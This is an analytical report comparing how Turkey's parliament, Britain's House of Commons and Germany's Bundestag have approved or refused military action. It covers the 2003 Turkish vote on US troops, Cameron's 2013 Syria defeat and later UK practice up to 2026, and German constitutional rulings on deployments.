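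It is less certain how many of the government's own members deserted it, because the vote was secret. Arınç told the parliamentary staff not to give the individual results to anyone, including him. Taydaş and Özdamar count 361 AKP members present, of whom 97 did not vote yes. This assumes that all 264 votes in favour came from the AKP, which is reasonable because every CHP member had announced that they would vote against the motion. If the other 172 members present all voted no, then 78 AKP members also voted no and 19 abstained. Migdalovitz gives 99 AKP votes against and 19 abstentions, but with the other 172 that would make 271 votes against the motion, more than were cast.

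At a party meeting on the morning of the vote, Erdoğan asked each member to write down how he or she would vote. About 30 reportedly said that they would oppose the motion and 15 that they would abstain, which would have left 316 votes in favour, 49 more than necessary. Taydaş and Özdamar report that he expected to win by about that margin, so he decided not to impose a party line. More than half of the members who would not support the motion had not disclosed this at the meeting.

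### The lost aid and the later votes

The Turkish stock market fell by 12.5 per cent the following Monday. Party leaders discussed holding a second vote under a binding party line, according to DW's *Turkish Leadership Weighs Second Vote on U.S. Troops* (2003), and American commanders kept their ships off the coast in case there was one. The AKP decided against a second vote, and Washington withdrew the $6 billion. The 4th Infantry Division was to have opened the northern front, but the roughly 36 ships carrying its equipment eventually left for Kuwait.

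The United States now wanted only Turkey's airspace. Even France and Germany, which opposed the war, had opened theirs. Turkish officials said overflights also needed parliament's consent, and on 20 March, after the war had begun, members approved them by 332 votes to 202, with one abstention. The same motion authorised sending Turkish troops to northern Iraq. It did not open Turkish air bases to the Americans, and Erdoğan had ruled out their use even for refuelling, as RFE/RL (2003) reported. The government then kept the airspace closed for another day while it tried to win American agreement to the Turkish deployment, and Turkey became the last NATO member to grant access.

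In April Congress still approved $1 billion for Turkey, which could support loans of up to $8.5 billion. Turkey would lose the aid if it sent troops into northern Iraq on its own, unless the secretary of state decided otherwise. Washington had been willing to have Turkish troops there in the proposals before 1 March, but the aid was now meant partly to keep them out.

In October the government asked parliament for permission to send Turkish soldiers to help the Americans stabilise Iraq. Parliament agreed on 7 October by 358 votes to 183, with two abstentions. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Ankara might send up to 12,000 troops for a year. Hours before the vote, Iraq's American-backed Governing Council had said it would accept no troops from neighbouring states. Because Iraqi opposition continued, Turkey never sent the soldiers.

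In the table below, the last column gives half of all votes cast, abstentions included, rounded up to the next whole number.

| Date in 2003 | What the motion allowed | For | Against | Abstained | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | American personnel to upgrade bases and ports | 308 | 193 | 9 | 256 |
| 1 March | Up to 62,000 American troops in Turkey; Turkish troops abroad | 264 | 250 | 19 | 267 |
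| 20 March | American overflights; Turkish troops abroad | 332 | 202 | 1 | 268 |
| 7 October | Turkish troops in Iraq | 358 | 183 | 2 | 272 |

### Why a large majority lost

Most scholars who have studied the vote blame weak leadership. Erdoğan ran the party but was not yet prime minister, because a conviction for reciting a poem in public had barred him from parliament. Gül was prime minister and doubted the policy. Taydaş and Özdamar conclude that Erdoğan wanted the motion to pass without appearing to support it, because he feared a split in the party just before the 9 March by-election that would let him become prime minister. He hinted at his preference only minutes before members voted. *A Government Devoid of Strong Leadership* (2021) likewise argues that even a single-party government needs a strong leader to push its foreign policy through under such pressure. Kesgin attributes the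 different results of the two March votes partly to the different styles of Gül and Erdoğan.

The October vote is the best evidence for the divided-leadership explanation. By then Erdoğan had been prime minister for more than six months. He told his party's members that he would treat the vote as one of confidence in himself, and 358 of the 360 present supported him, although the public had turned further against the war. But the October motion admitted no American soldiers, and Saddam's government had already fallen. The February vote also counts against the explanation, because Erdoğan and Gül were sharing power just as awkwardly then and won with 52 votes to spare. Divided leadership endangered the government only when it asked its members for something they found hard to accept.

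Public opinion helps to explain why this motion was so hard to accept. In a Pew survey from the summer of 2002, 83 per cent of Turks opposed letting the United States use Turkish bases for a war in Iraq, and 13 per cent supported it. By the time of the vote, according to Turkey's ambassador in Washington, 95 per cent opposed the war. Members also heard opposition from their constituents, from religious groups and from newspapers of the left and the Islamist right. Yet opinion was overwhelmingly hostile during all four votes, and the government won three of them. Public opposition seems to have been able to stop the deployment because party leaders had left their members free to respond to it.

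The influence of religion is harder to assess. Taydaş and Özdamar's interviews suggest that members of the AKP's Islamist wing did not want to help invade a Muslim neighbour. Necmettin Erbakan, the former prime minister who had led the older Islamist parties, reportedly warned members that they would "pay for it in the afterlife" if they failed to defeat the motion. Gasparetto (2020), in *Turkish AK Parti's Posture towards the 2003 War in Iraq*, argues that religion was only an intervening factor beside security concerns. The vote partly supports this argument, since about two thirds of the votes against came from the CHP, a secular party, and the AKP's own doubters included nationalists afraid of a Kurdish state and Kurds afraid of the Turkish army. But the government had no chance of winning the CHP's votes. Among the 97 deputies it could have won over, religious feeling could easily have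 moved the few who decided the result.

Doubts about legitimacy gave all these groups a respectable reason to refuse. A new Security Council resolution would have met Sezer's objection and removed the opposition's main legal argument. It might also have given wavering AKP deputies a way to justify a yes vote to their constituents. The council never passed such a resolution, so these effects can't be tested.

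There is stronger evidence that the generals' silence mattered, because some members offered to change their votes after Özkök spoke. Such offers were easy to make once the vote was over, but only three had to be sincere for the motion to have passed if he had spoken earlier. Later that month, the veteran Turkish diplomat Turkmen (2003) emphasized inexperience in *Whither U.S.-Turkish Relations?*, since most of the AKP's members had never held elected office. The failed straw poll does look like a result of inexperience.

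The margin was only three votes, so almost any of these causes may have been enough to decide the outcome, and it is probably a mistake to look for a single one. An explanation should instead account for why 97 members withheld their support when the leadership expected about 45 to do so. A binding party line was the measure most likely to have changed the result. The government could have imposed one that morning but did not because it thought it was winning.

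### The effect on the war

The refusal changed the invasion plan. No American armoured division attacked from the north. Instead, the 173rd Airborne Brigade, a far smaller force than the one planned, flew through Turkish airspace, parachuted into northern Iraq and worked alongside Kurdish fighters.

The refusal may have prolonged the war, but this is disputed. Migdalovitz writes that without a northern front, Saddam could move infantry and Republican Guard units south to reinforce Baghdad, which might have raised American casualties. On 27 March Wolfowitz told a congressional committee that there was "no question" the war would be closer to its end with an American armoured force in the north. However, he had led much of the negotiation with Turkey and was speaking about a week into the fighting. Baghdad fell on 9 April. A northern front might have brought that forward by some days, but the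 worst outcomes planners had feared without one did not happen.

The weakness of the American force mattered more in the northern cities. On 10 April Kurdish militia entered Kirkuk, the centre of an oil region that Turkey was determined to keep out of Kurdish hands. American armour arrived only three days later. A division coming from Turkey would probably have reached the city before the militia.

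But the vote also removed the danger of fighting between Turkish and Kurdish forces. The plan would have brought up to 40,000 Turkish soldiers into northern Iraq behind the Americans. The Kurdish leader Massoud Barzani had rejected any Turkish intervention, and other officials of his party predicted clashes. American diplomats spent much of March and April persuading Ankara to keep its army at home, and no large Turkish force crossed the border. Had the motion passed, the United States would have gained its northern front but might have had to police a second conflict between two of its partners.

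## Britain's vote against striking Syria in 2013 and its aftermath

In August 2013, British prime minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to vote on strikes against Syria, lost by 13 votes and kept British forces out. He could have ordered the strikes without a vote under the royal prerogative, whereas Turkey's constitution had required its government to ask parliament in 2003.

### How MPs came to expect a vote

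During the two world wars, the Commons normally debated military action only after it had begun, and governments largely continued this practice until the end of the century. In the late 1990s, MPs complained that ministers were reluctant to offer a vote on Kosovo. According to the Institute for Government, ministers made statements and held debates on Afghanistan but never tabled a motion that let the House express a view.

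Tony Blair changed this in March 2003, when he put the invasion of Iraq to the Commons and indicated that he could not commit troops without its support. He won easily because the Conservative opposition voted with him, although 139 Labour MPs defied their party's instructions. The Conversation's *Commons rejects Cameron plea for Syria strikes, rewrites special relationship* describes this rebellion as the largest by a governing party's MPs on any subject in modern British politics.

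Blair had relied heavily on intelligence to argue that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but the occupying forces found no stockpiles. This left MPs who had believed him with a stronger claim to be consulted about the next war and less trust in any prime minister who proposed one.

Ministers later wrote their 2011 undertaking to allow a prior debate into the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how government works. BFPG's *Government Foreign Policy Must Reckon with an Increasingly Muscular Parliament* treats the 2011 vote for strikes on Libya as the first real use of the convention. The convention was loose from the start, because promising a debate is not quite the same as promising to obey the result. In 2013 ministers sent military assets to Mali without prior approval, on the grounds that Britain was answering an emergency request and its forces had no combat role.

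### The debate of 29 August 2013

On the morning of 21 August 2013, three hospitals around Damascus took in about 3,600 patients with symptoms of chemical poisoning, and at least 350 of them died. Cameron gave these figures, from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, when he opened the Commons debate eight days later. He had discussed a possible military response with President Obama the weekend before the debate, then recalled MPs from their summer recess.

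The government's motion, printed in full in the official record, Hansard's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), asked the House to agree that a humanitarian response "may, if necessary, require military action", limited to deterring further use of chemical weapons. It did not authorise an attack. Before any direct British involvement, United Nations inspectors would report, the Security Council would consider their findings, and the Commons would vote again. Labour's closing speaker said that ministers had conceded this second vote only late the previous day.

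The concession won some support. A Conservative who had expected to oppose the government told Cameron it would help in deciding how to vote, and another agreed to back the motion only because of it. But it also made the urgent recall of Parliament harder to explain. One MP said everything in the motion could have waited until Monday, and suspected that Cameron had recalled Parliament to provide cover for an attack that weekend. Cameron replied that no action could follow without the inspectors' report, further steps at the UN and another vote.

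Cameron published two documents before the vote. One was a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. The committee thought it "highly likely" that the Syrian regime was responsible for the chemical attack, because the regime had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before and the opposition could not have carried out an attack on this scale. But it had only "some intelligence" pointing to the regime's guilt in this attack, and it struggled to explain the motive. The other was a page-and-a-half summary of the government's legal position, which held that Britain could lawfully intervene on humanitarian grounds even if the Security Council did not agree. Cameron would not publish the attorney general's full advice.

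Labour's leader, Ed Miliband, proposed an amendment that also left military action open, but on stricter terms. It required "compelling evidence" of the regime's guilt, a Security Council vote (though not necessarily a favourable one), and a time limit on any action. Cameron said the amendment had much to commend it, but he opposed it because it did not state that chemical weapons had caused the deaths on 21 August or blame President Assad for them.

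MPs rejected the amendment by 332 to 220 and then the government's motion by 285 to 272. Thirty Conservatives and nine of their Liberal Democrat coalition partners voted against the government, according to Channel 4 News (2013). An early newspaper report preserved by News Sniffer estimated that another 31 Conservatives and 14 Liberal Democrats did not vote, despite a three-line whip, a party's strictest instruction to attend and vote with it.

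Miliband immediately asked Cameron to promise that he would not use the royal prerogative to act regardless. Cameron answered that the House had passed neither text, but that Parliament, "reflecting the views of the British people", clearly did not want military action. "I get that and the government will act accordingly," he said (New Statesman, 2013).

Cameron treated the defeat of a conditional motion as a final refusal, which went further than the votes did. The two rejected texts had attracted 492 votes between them, and either would have left Britain free to strike later. He could have returned with a new motion once the inspectors had reported, as the Turkish government could have done after its own defeat. His choice left the American and French governments to decide whether to go on without him. No court or statute required him to rule out a strike, and a different prime minister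 might have read the same result as a request for better evidence.

### Why the government lost

The government lost by 13 votes, so small failures of party management could have decided the result. It would have won by one if seven of the 39 rebels had changed sides, or if 14 of its absent MPs had voted for the motion. The Spectator's *Syria* lists 14 Conservatives and Liberal Democrats who voted on Labour's amendment but not on the government's motion. Two, Justine Greening and Mark Simmonds, were ministers. No MP from either governing party had supported the amendment, so all 14 had just voted with the government.

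Some of the 14 probably abstained on purpose, and better whipping would not have recovered them. Labour had absentees too. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2013) shows that 43 Labour MPs missed the vote on their party's amendment, while the New Statesman put the number of Labour MPs away from Parliament at about 30. Even if every absentee on both sides had turned up and followed the party line, the result would have been too close to call. Cameron may have lost the vote because of poor whipping, but that does not explain why a government with a working majority of about 80 was in danger of losing.

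Labour's decision to oppose Cameron explains his defeat. The Conversation points out that Labour's leadership had supported the government of the day in every other vote on military action since the Suez crisis of 1956. Blair survived 139 rebels in 2003 because the opposition supported him, whereas 39 were enough to defeat Cameron. In *The Commons vote on Syria* (2013), the Centre for European Reform blamed party manoeuvring and a revolt by Conservative isolationists. Strong sees both opportunism and memories of Iraq in Labour's position. Cameron's own tactics also deserve some of the blame. He had already accepted most of what Miliband wanted, and if he had accepted Labour's amendment, the two front benches together would almost certainly have carried it.

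Iraq helps to explain why so many MPs were unwilling to give the government the benefit of the doubt. Cameron himself recalled sitting in the Commons in 2003, wanting to believe everything Blair told him. He said the episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and that he had told Obama Britain would therefore have to proceed in small steps. One MP said the ghost of Hans Blix, the UN's chief weapons inspector in 2003, haunted the debate even more than Blair's, because Parliament should have given Blix more time. The subject was especially sensitive for Liberal Democrats because their party had won respect by opposing the Iraq war, as The Independent noted.

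Cameron tried to get round this distrust by relying less on secret intelligence. He told MPs that no single piece of it proved the case and asked them to judge from the videos, the hospital reports and the regime's known arsenal. When an MP suggested letting Parliament's security-cleared intelligence committee examine the secret material, he agreed to consider it but warned against treating intelligence as a "quasi-religious cult". This was a sensible lesson to draw from 2003, but it meant asking sceptical MPs to accept a judgement of probability when Labour was calling for "compelling evidence".

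MPs had backed action in Libya two years earlier despite the same memories of Iraq, so distrust alone can't explain the defeat. The Security Council had authorised force in Libya but had not done so in Syria. The Conservative MP Sarah Wollaston said she would vote against the 2013 motion because it asked her to agree that unilateral Western action was legal. The failure over Iraq seems to have influenced MPs most when they had to rely on the government's word about both the facts and the law.

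The purpose of the strikes was also vague. Jack Straw, foreign secretary at the time of the Iraq invasion, cited an estimate by America's most senior military officer that fully degrading Syria's chemical weapons would take hundreds of ships and aircraft, thousands of ground troops and $1 billion a month. Cameron said he had in mind a much smaller operation to deter the use of these weapons, but he could not promise that it would work or that Britain would not have to repeat it. Strong attributes the defeat to "woolly strategic thinking as much as anything else".

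Cameron attributed the defeat to public opinion that night, and speakers on both sides agreed that voters were wary. Wollaston said the country was almost unanimously opposed to unilateral Western intervention. MPs often make such claims about their constituents, and it's hard to tell from a debate how many MPs' votes public opinion changed. Its influence is clearer in Cameron's decision not to seek another vote, since a government that expected the public to come round would have had good reason to try again.

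Labour's opposition is the only one of these causes without which the government would certainly have won. Distrust after Iraq was probably the main cause of the rebellion, and it made Labour's stricter conditions easy to defend.

### Votes and exceptions, 2014 to 2024

Strong was among the many observers who thought in 2013 that a new constitutional convention had emerged. The law had not changed, but he expected the precedents set by Blair and Cameron to make refusing a vote politically damaging for future governments. He also saw little point in refusing one unless most MPs opposed the policy, in which case ministers would do better to change the policy.

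After the 2013 vote, Cameron asked MPs to approve operations against the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015, and won both times. Strong thinks he felt a moral obligation to consult them. But Cameron never accepted that he had to consult them on every military action. In August 2015 he approved two drone strikes on Islamic State members in Syria without asking MPs. He said the threat was imminent and the operation needed speed and secrecy, and few MPs objected.

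No government wrote the rule into law. William Hague promised legislation as foreign secretary in 2011, but ministers later dropped the idea. Strong argues that a workable war powers act would need so many exceptions that it might move political arguments about a war into the courts. In 2019 a Commons committee on the constitution proposed something weaker, a resolution in which MPs would set out when they expected to be consulted. PoliticsHome reported that the committee also wanted ministers to share sensitive information with MPs regularly, in place of what it called "selective disclosure". Nothing came of the resolution, partly because it would not have bound anyone.

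The precedent of 2013 did little to restrain Theresa May, who did not share Cameron's view of it. In April 2018 she ordered strikes on Syrian chemical weapons facilities, an operation very similar to the one the Commons had stopped. She held no vote beforehand, explaining that Britain had to act during the Easter recess, and none afterwards. She told MPs that Parliament's job was to hold her to account, but that it was "my responsibility as Prime Minister to make these decisions". May also argued that governments need consult Parliament in advance only about large deployments of ground troops, a standard that would have excluded the operations in Libya and against Islamic State.

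MPs declined to censure Theresa May over the 2018 strikes on Syria. Many of her critics agreed with the strikes, which had ended without mishap, and several MPs who had voted against action in 2013 now said they had been wrong. In the 2018 debate, MPs focused on the results of having stayed out of Syria rather than on the Iraq war, as they had in 2013.

Rishi Sunak's government followed May's example when it struck the Houthis in Yemen late on Thursday 11 January 2024. The Commons was not sitting on the Friday, so MPs could not debate the attack beforehand, and ministers offered them a debate afterwards. The House of Commons Library had inferred from recent practice that governments needed prior approval for offensive or premeditated action. The strikes had been prepared over several days and so were premeditated in the ordinary sense, but ministers called them self-defence. Labour, then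 in opposition under Keir Starmer, supported the strikes.

### The American request for bases in 2026

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, a Labour MP reminded Prime Minister Starmer that, when he stood for the party leadership, he had said the Commons would vote on any decision about military action. That promise went further than the convention required.

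Starmer refused to let the Americans use British bases for the opening attack on Iran. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) attributes this to concern about complicity in another state's unlawful act. On 1 March he opened the bases for strikes on Iranian missile sites, which he called a "specific and limited defensive purpose" (*PM statement on Iran*, 2026).

In the Commons the next day, he used the same word to explain why there would be no vote. His exchanges with MPs, reproduced by Westminster Brief, contain the clearest statement of the convention by any recent prime minister. "There is no convention for a vote in relation to defensive action," he said; a vote was for sending forces on offensive action. He argued that there could be no such convention because defensive action had to be taken at very short notice, as with his order to put British jets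 in the air on the Saturday and his decision about the bases on the Sunday evening.

The argument is strong for the jets, because nobody expects pilots to wait for Parliament to vote while missiles are heading towards British personnel. It is weaker for the bases, because Starmer's permission was open-ended and Parliament met the day after he gave it. Even if there was no time for a vote on 1 March, he could have held one later on whether the permission should continue.

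Several MPs objected to the word "defensive". One called a "defensive strike" a contradiction in terms. Another pointed out that the same reasoning would allow the Royal Air Force to bomb the Iranian missile sites, and Starmer did not answer directly. A group of MPs wrote to him on 5 March that under his reasoning "almost any attack on anybody can be classified as defensive", according to *MPs warn Keir Starmer’s decisions could drag Britain into “illegal and catastrophic war with Iran”*, published by Peoples Dispatch.

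They overstated a real problem, because the government's legal summary did set limits. It covered only missile facilities that Iran had used against countries outside the war. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) observes that American crews flying from Britain were therefore not supposed to protect American forces or Israel, a restriction they might find hard to accept in the middle of a war. Just Security adds that the American military runs its offensive and defensive operations through the same bases, commanders and supply lines, and that Britain may not have known enough about individual missions to tell which were defensive.

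When an MP asked whether the government could refuse individual targets, Al Carns, a defence minister, restated the limits and declined to say more for reasons of operational security (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026). MPs had no list of targets, so they could not check the government's claim that the strikes were defensive.

On 23 March, three days after ministers widened the permission to cover threats to shipping in Hormuz, the defence secretary, John Healey, told the Commons that there had been "no change in the principles" behind it. The Liberal Democrats' spokesman asked whether the definition of "defensive" had changed since the House last sat. It had broadened, because the original case rested on missile attacks against countries in the region and the new one also covered attacks on merchant ships. The MP Diane Abbott asked for a debate like the one on Iraq if Britain became more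 deeply involved, and Healey replied that Britain would not be drawn into the wider war. *Starmer permission for US use of British bases must have Parliamentary vote* (2026), a Liberal Democrats statement, demanded a vote on the terms of the agreement.

The following day Carns answered a question that an MP had tabled on 20 February, a week before the war began. The MP had asked for a promise that foreign forces would not launch operations from British air bases without parliamentary approval. Carns said ministers consider such permissions case by case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Operations* (2026).

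### Three bills to require a vote

Opposition and independent MPs have proposed three laws that would take the decision to join military action away from ministers. The proposals differ most on foreign use of British bases.

| Bill | Sponsor | British deployments | Foreign use of British bases | Exceptions named in the long title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Action Bill (2025) | Richard Foord, Liberal Democrat | Approval required | Not mentioned | Emergencies; treaty obligations; some approval after the event |
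| Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill (March 2026) | Ellie Chowns, Green | Commons resolution required in advance | Equivalent requirements | None |
| Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill (March 2026) | Jeremy Corbyn, independent | Approval required | Approval required; permission withdrawn if refused | "Certain exemptions"; some approval after the event |

Foord's bill, described in UK Parliament's *Military Action Bill* (2025), would not have applied to Starmer's decision, because lending a base does not deploy British forces. Chowns's bill would have applied, and it would also require ministers to publish an assessment of whether the operation was lawful and its objective achievable (Westminster Brief's *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* (2026)). Corbyn's bill most closely fits the events of March 2026. Under its long title, given in UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary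 Approval) (No. 2) Bill* (2026), ministers might still act first in some circumstances, but they would have to withdraw permission for a base if Parliament then refused approval.

None of the three bills is likely to become law. All are presentation bills, which MPs introduce without a speech, usually to register a position. Corbyn's had 11 co-sponsors, and its second reading was set for 17 April, when the Commons did not expect to sit, as the World Socialist Web Site (2026) scornfully noted. A separate motion urging the government to reverse its decision on the bases had been signed by 27 of the 650 MPs, according to UK Parliament's list (2026).

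These numbers also suggest that fear of defeat was not why Starmer avoided a vote. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, backed the American attack and complained that he had taken too long to open the bases, so her party would have found it awkward to vote against opening them. But a vote would have exposed divisions among Labour MPs and made it harder to refuse another vote when the permission widened.

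### Burnham's decision in July

American strikes on Iran resumed in July, just as Andy Burnham was replacing Starmer as prime minister. Ministers and officials discussed whether to keep approving the use of the bases. They were particularly worried by President Trump's threats to bomb civilian infrastructure, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK's Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026).

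Burnham approved US use of British bases within days of taking office, on the same understanding that the strikes were defensive. His office made no statement, and the public learned of the decision from a Bloomberg report. The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* relayed that report on 21 July. Starmer had at least announced his permission on video and answered MPs' questions about it the next day. Iran's foreign ministry did not accept the distinction between defensive and offensive strikes and called the British decision an "act of aggression" (Xinhua's *Tehran condemns London's decision to allow U.S. use of British bases* (2026)).

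It would be difficult to call this an emergency, because the permission had existed for more than four months, the government had discussed it at length, and the new prime minister had followed the discussions before he took office. On the Library's reading of past practice, the decision was as premeditated as such a decision can be. The only ground for exempting it from the convention was its description as "defensive".

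### Whether the convention still binds

Strong no longer thinks the votes of 2003 and 2013 created a firm rule. Comparing 2013 with 2018, he concludes that four things determine whether MPs get a vote: the prime minister's own view, the balance of opinion within and between the parties, the earlier wars MPs have in mind, and the kind of operation proposed. He adds that this combination makes future cases hard to predict.

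The record since 2003 supports him.

| Year | Action | Vote in the Commons | Main reason for acting without a prior vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | Won, 412 to 149 | |
| 2011 | Strikes on Libya | Won | |
| 2013 | Support in Mali | None beforehand | Emergency request; no combat role |
| 2013 | Possible strikes on Syria | Lost, 272 to 285 | |
| 2014 | Strikes on Islamic State in Iraq | Won | |
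| 2015 | Two drone strikes in Syria | None beforehand | Imminent threat; secrecy |
| 2015 | Strikes on Islamic State in Syria | Won | |
| 2018 | Strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites | None | Humanitarian need; recess |
| 2024 | Strikes on the Houthis | None beforehand | Self-defence |
| 2026 | American use of bases against Iran | None on the permission | Defensive action |

The reasons in the last column vary, but in every case the government alone decided that they applied. A British prime minister who expects to lose can look for an exception before the vote, whereas a Turkish prime minister would have needed a plausible legal argument to do so in 2003. Cameron's defeat therefore looks unusual, because it required a prime minister who felt bound to ask Parliament, an opposition willing to refuse, and an operation slow enough for Parliament to meet first.

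The convention still has some force. Starmer accepted that sending British forces on offensive action would require a vote, and even May's narrower version covered a ground war on the scale of Iraq. A government that proposed such a war without consulting the Commons would have to reject what its predecessors had said. For an ally, the British veto is therefore a serious risk in a large, openly offensive campaign with a long build-up, but a small one if the request is for air strikes or the use of a runway and can be presented as defensive.

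The next test may be in the Strait of Hormuz. By August 2026, the government was planning a "defensive military mission" to secure the strait after the conflict, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). In October, the Burnham government was asked what diplomatic steps it was taking there. Its answer, published as UK Parliament's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), described meetings with Arab and European partners and work through the UN. It did not mention a vote on the mission, though the question had not asked about one. British planners have been working on options for the strait since March, so ministers will have had ample time to consult the Commons before any ships sail, although the rule Starmer laid down would not require them to.

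## Germany's requirement of Bundestag approval

German lawyers call the requirement of a Bundestag vote the parliamentary reservation. Judges make the final decision on which operations need a vote, and they have ruled that a defensive purpose makes no difference. In Britain, ministers decide for themselves whether an operation is "defensive" and therefore exempt from a vote.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also limits the purposes for which the government may use the armed forces, the Bundeswehr. This limit applies however the Bundestag votes, so even unanimous approval could not make a war of aggression lawful. A peacekeeping mission with a permitted purpose would still be unlawful if the government sent armed troops without the Bundestag's approval.

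### The limit on purpose and the 1994 judgment

Article 26 of the Basic Law forbids acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations, especially preparing a war of aggression. Article 87a allows the government to use the armed forces for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. Article 24(2) lets Germany join a "system of mutual collective security" to preserve peace, but does not specify whether German soldiers may fight for it far from Germany.

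The question became urgent in 1993, when the government approved deployments in Bosnia and Somalia. The Free Democrats (FDP), part of the governing coalition, took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court, and the opposition Social Democrats (SPD) later did the same. The court's judgment of 12 July 1994 allowed such missions (*Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*, 1994). The judges reasoned that membership of a collective security system brings duties, so Article 24(2) also permits Germany to deploy forces within the system's framework and under its rules. Article 87a did not prohibit this. But the court required the government to obtain the Bundestag's consent, in principle beforehand, for any deployment of armed forces.

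No article of the Basic Law states this general requirement. The judges inferred it from the defence provisions taken together and from German constitutional tradition since 1918. Wagner (2017) writes in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* that many constitutional lawyers thought this rather bold, but credits the judgment with calming a heated dispute. It allowed Germany to contribute to missions abroad, as the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) wanted, and gave the Greens and much of the SPD, who distrusted such missions, a parliamentary check on them.

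The judgment also defined a system of mutual collective security as one that has rules for preserving peace and its own organisation, binds its members to keep the peace with one another, and gives each of them security. A defensive alliance such as NATO can qualify if it is strictly committed to peace. In a later case about NATO's 1999 Strategic Concept, the Federal Constitutional Court (2001) held that the government could help develop the alliance without new approval from the Bundestag, but not in a direction that abandoned the preservation of peace.

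### Coalitions and the mission against Islamic State

An ad hoc coalition has no founding treaty and usually no organisation of its own, so it does not fit the 1994 definition. A German government can still join one if it can argue that the operation exercises rights or carries out duties under a system Germany already belongs to.

After the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, France invoked the European Union's mutual defence clause, and the UN Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures", in compliance with international law, against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Germany offered up to 1,200 soldiers for an American-led coalition that belonged to neither the UN nor NATO. The government cited three legal grounds: the right of collective self-defence in the UN Charter, the Security Council's resolution and, for the support it gave France, the EU clause.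 The Bundestag approved the mission on 4 December by 445 votes to 145, with seven abstentions. German forces escorted a French aircraft carrier, flew reconnaissance and refuelled coalition jets.

The Left party sued, arguing that the mission fell outside any collective security system and therefore violated the Bundestag's rights. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) dismissed the case as inadmissible. A parliamentary group can go to court to defend the Bundestag's rights, even against the majority's wishes, but it can't use that procedure to obtain a general review of a mission's legality. The Bundestag had approved the treaties on which the mission rested, and the government had wide latitude in applying them.

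The judges asked only whether the government's reading of the treaties went "beyond what can be reasonably argued" (as quoted in GPIL's *German Constitutional Court considers self-defence against non-state actors a tenable interpretation*, 2019), and they found its view of self-defence tenable. Just Security's *The German Constitutional Court on the Right of Self-Defense Against ISIS* notes that they therefore did not have to decide firmly whether the operation was lawful, although Syria had repeatedly protested that it was not.

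The limit on purpose is therefore loose in practice. A chancellor who wants to join a coalition needs a defensible legal argument that links it to the UN, NATO or the EU, and the court is unlikely to examine that argument closely. Such an argument would be harder to make for a war like the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026, which Merz himself said was not a matter for NATO.

### The Parliamentary Participation Act

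For a decade after 1994, the Bundestag handled deployments under its ordinary procedures for bills and motions. The Parliamentary Participation Act then set out a separate procedure. The governing SPD and Greens passed it in 2004 against the votes of the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the radical left.

The *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2005) requires the government to send its motion to the Bundestag in good time before a deployment begins. The motion must give the proposed terms of the mandate, such as the task, area and number of troops, along with the legal basis, the expected cost and how the government will pay it.

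Members can accept or reject the motion but cannot amend it. The bill's explanatory memorandum, the Bundestag's *Begründung Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, says that only a vote on the whole motion respects the government's own responsibility for the deployment. Members who want a smaller force or a narrower area must persuade ministers before the motion is final, or settle for a government declaration on the record. They also cannot order a mission the government does not want. The Foreign Affairs Committee takes the lead in examining each request, but the Defence Committee's opinion carries particular weight, according to the Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr*.

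Preparation and planning do not need the Bundestag's consent, which is probably why the government could move two ships towards Djibouti in June 2026 before asking for a mandate for Hormuz. The memorandum also exempts soldiers who serve in the permanent headquarters of NATO and similar organisations, but not those who join a headquarters set up for a particular armed operation.

The simplified procedure, under which a motion can pass without a vote, covers only missions that are small, plainly of minor importance and not part of a war. Examples include a scouting party armed for self-defence and individual soldiers on exchange with an allied army. The government used the procedure four times in 2005 and 2006 to extend support for missions in Sudan and its Darfur region. Wagner found that the government had not used it since, because the parties had come to agree that a deployment deserves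 a recorded vote.

In an emergency that allows no delay, the government may start a mission before the Bundestag votes. It may also rescue people from special danger without a prior vote for as long as a public debate would put their lives at risk. In both cases, ministers must inform the Bundestag before and during the mission and request its approval as soon as they can. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must end the mission.

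The Act also settled that the Bundestag can revoke its consent on its own authority. If the government applies to extend a mission, the mission counts as approved until two sitting days after members receive the motion, so the mandate does not lapse merely because the Bundestag is in recess.

### German crews over Turkey

The hardest cases concern soldiers who are close to a war but have not fired a shot. In February 2003 Turkey feared an Iraqi attack and asked its NATO allies for consultations. NATO sent Patriot air-defence missiles and eventually four AWACS aircraft. AWACS carry no weapons, but they can detect other aircraft some 400 kilometres away and direct fighters towards them. The first two aircraft arrived three days before Turkey's parliament failed to admit the American invasion force. Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights.

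Chancellor Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag that these were routine flights and needed no resolution. The FDP, by then in opposition, proposed requiring the government to ask for approval. The Bundestag rejected the proposal by 303 votes to 274. The FDP then went to court and won five years later.

The government had argued that it needed the Bundestag's consent only once German soldiers used force. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) rejected this because the Bundestag would then always vote too late. The judges also declined to require consent whenever fighting is theoretically possible, since that is true almost wherever armed forces operate. They required consent when there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. There must be tangible evidence that the mission may lead to force, based on its purpose, the military situation and the soldiers'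 powers. Involvement must also be close at hand.

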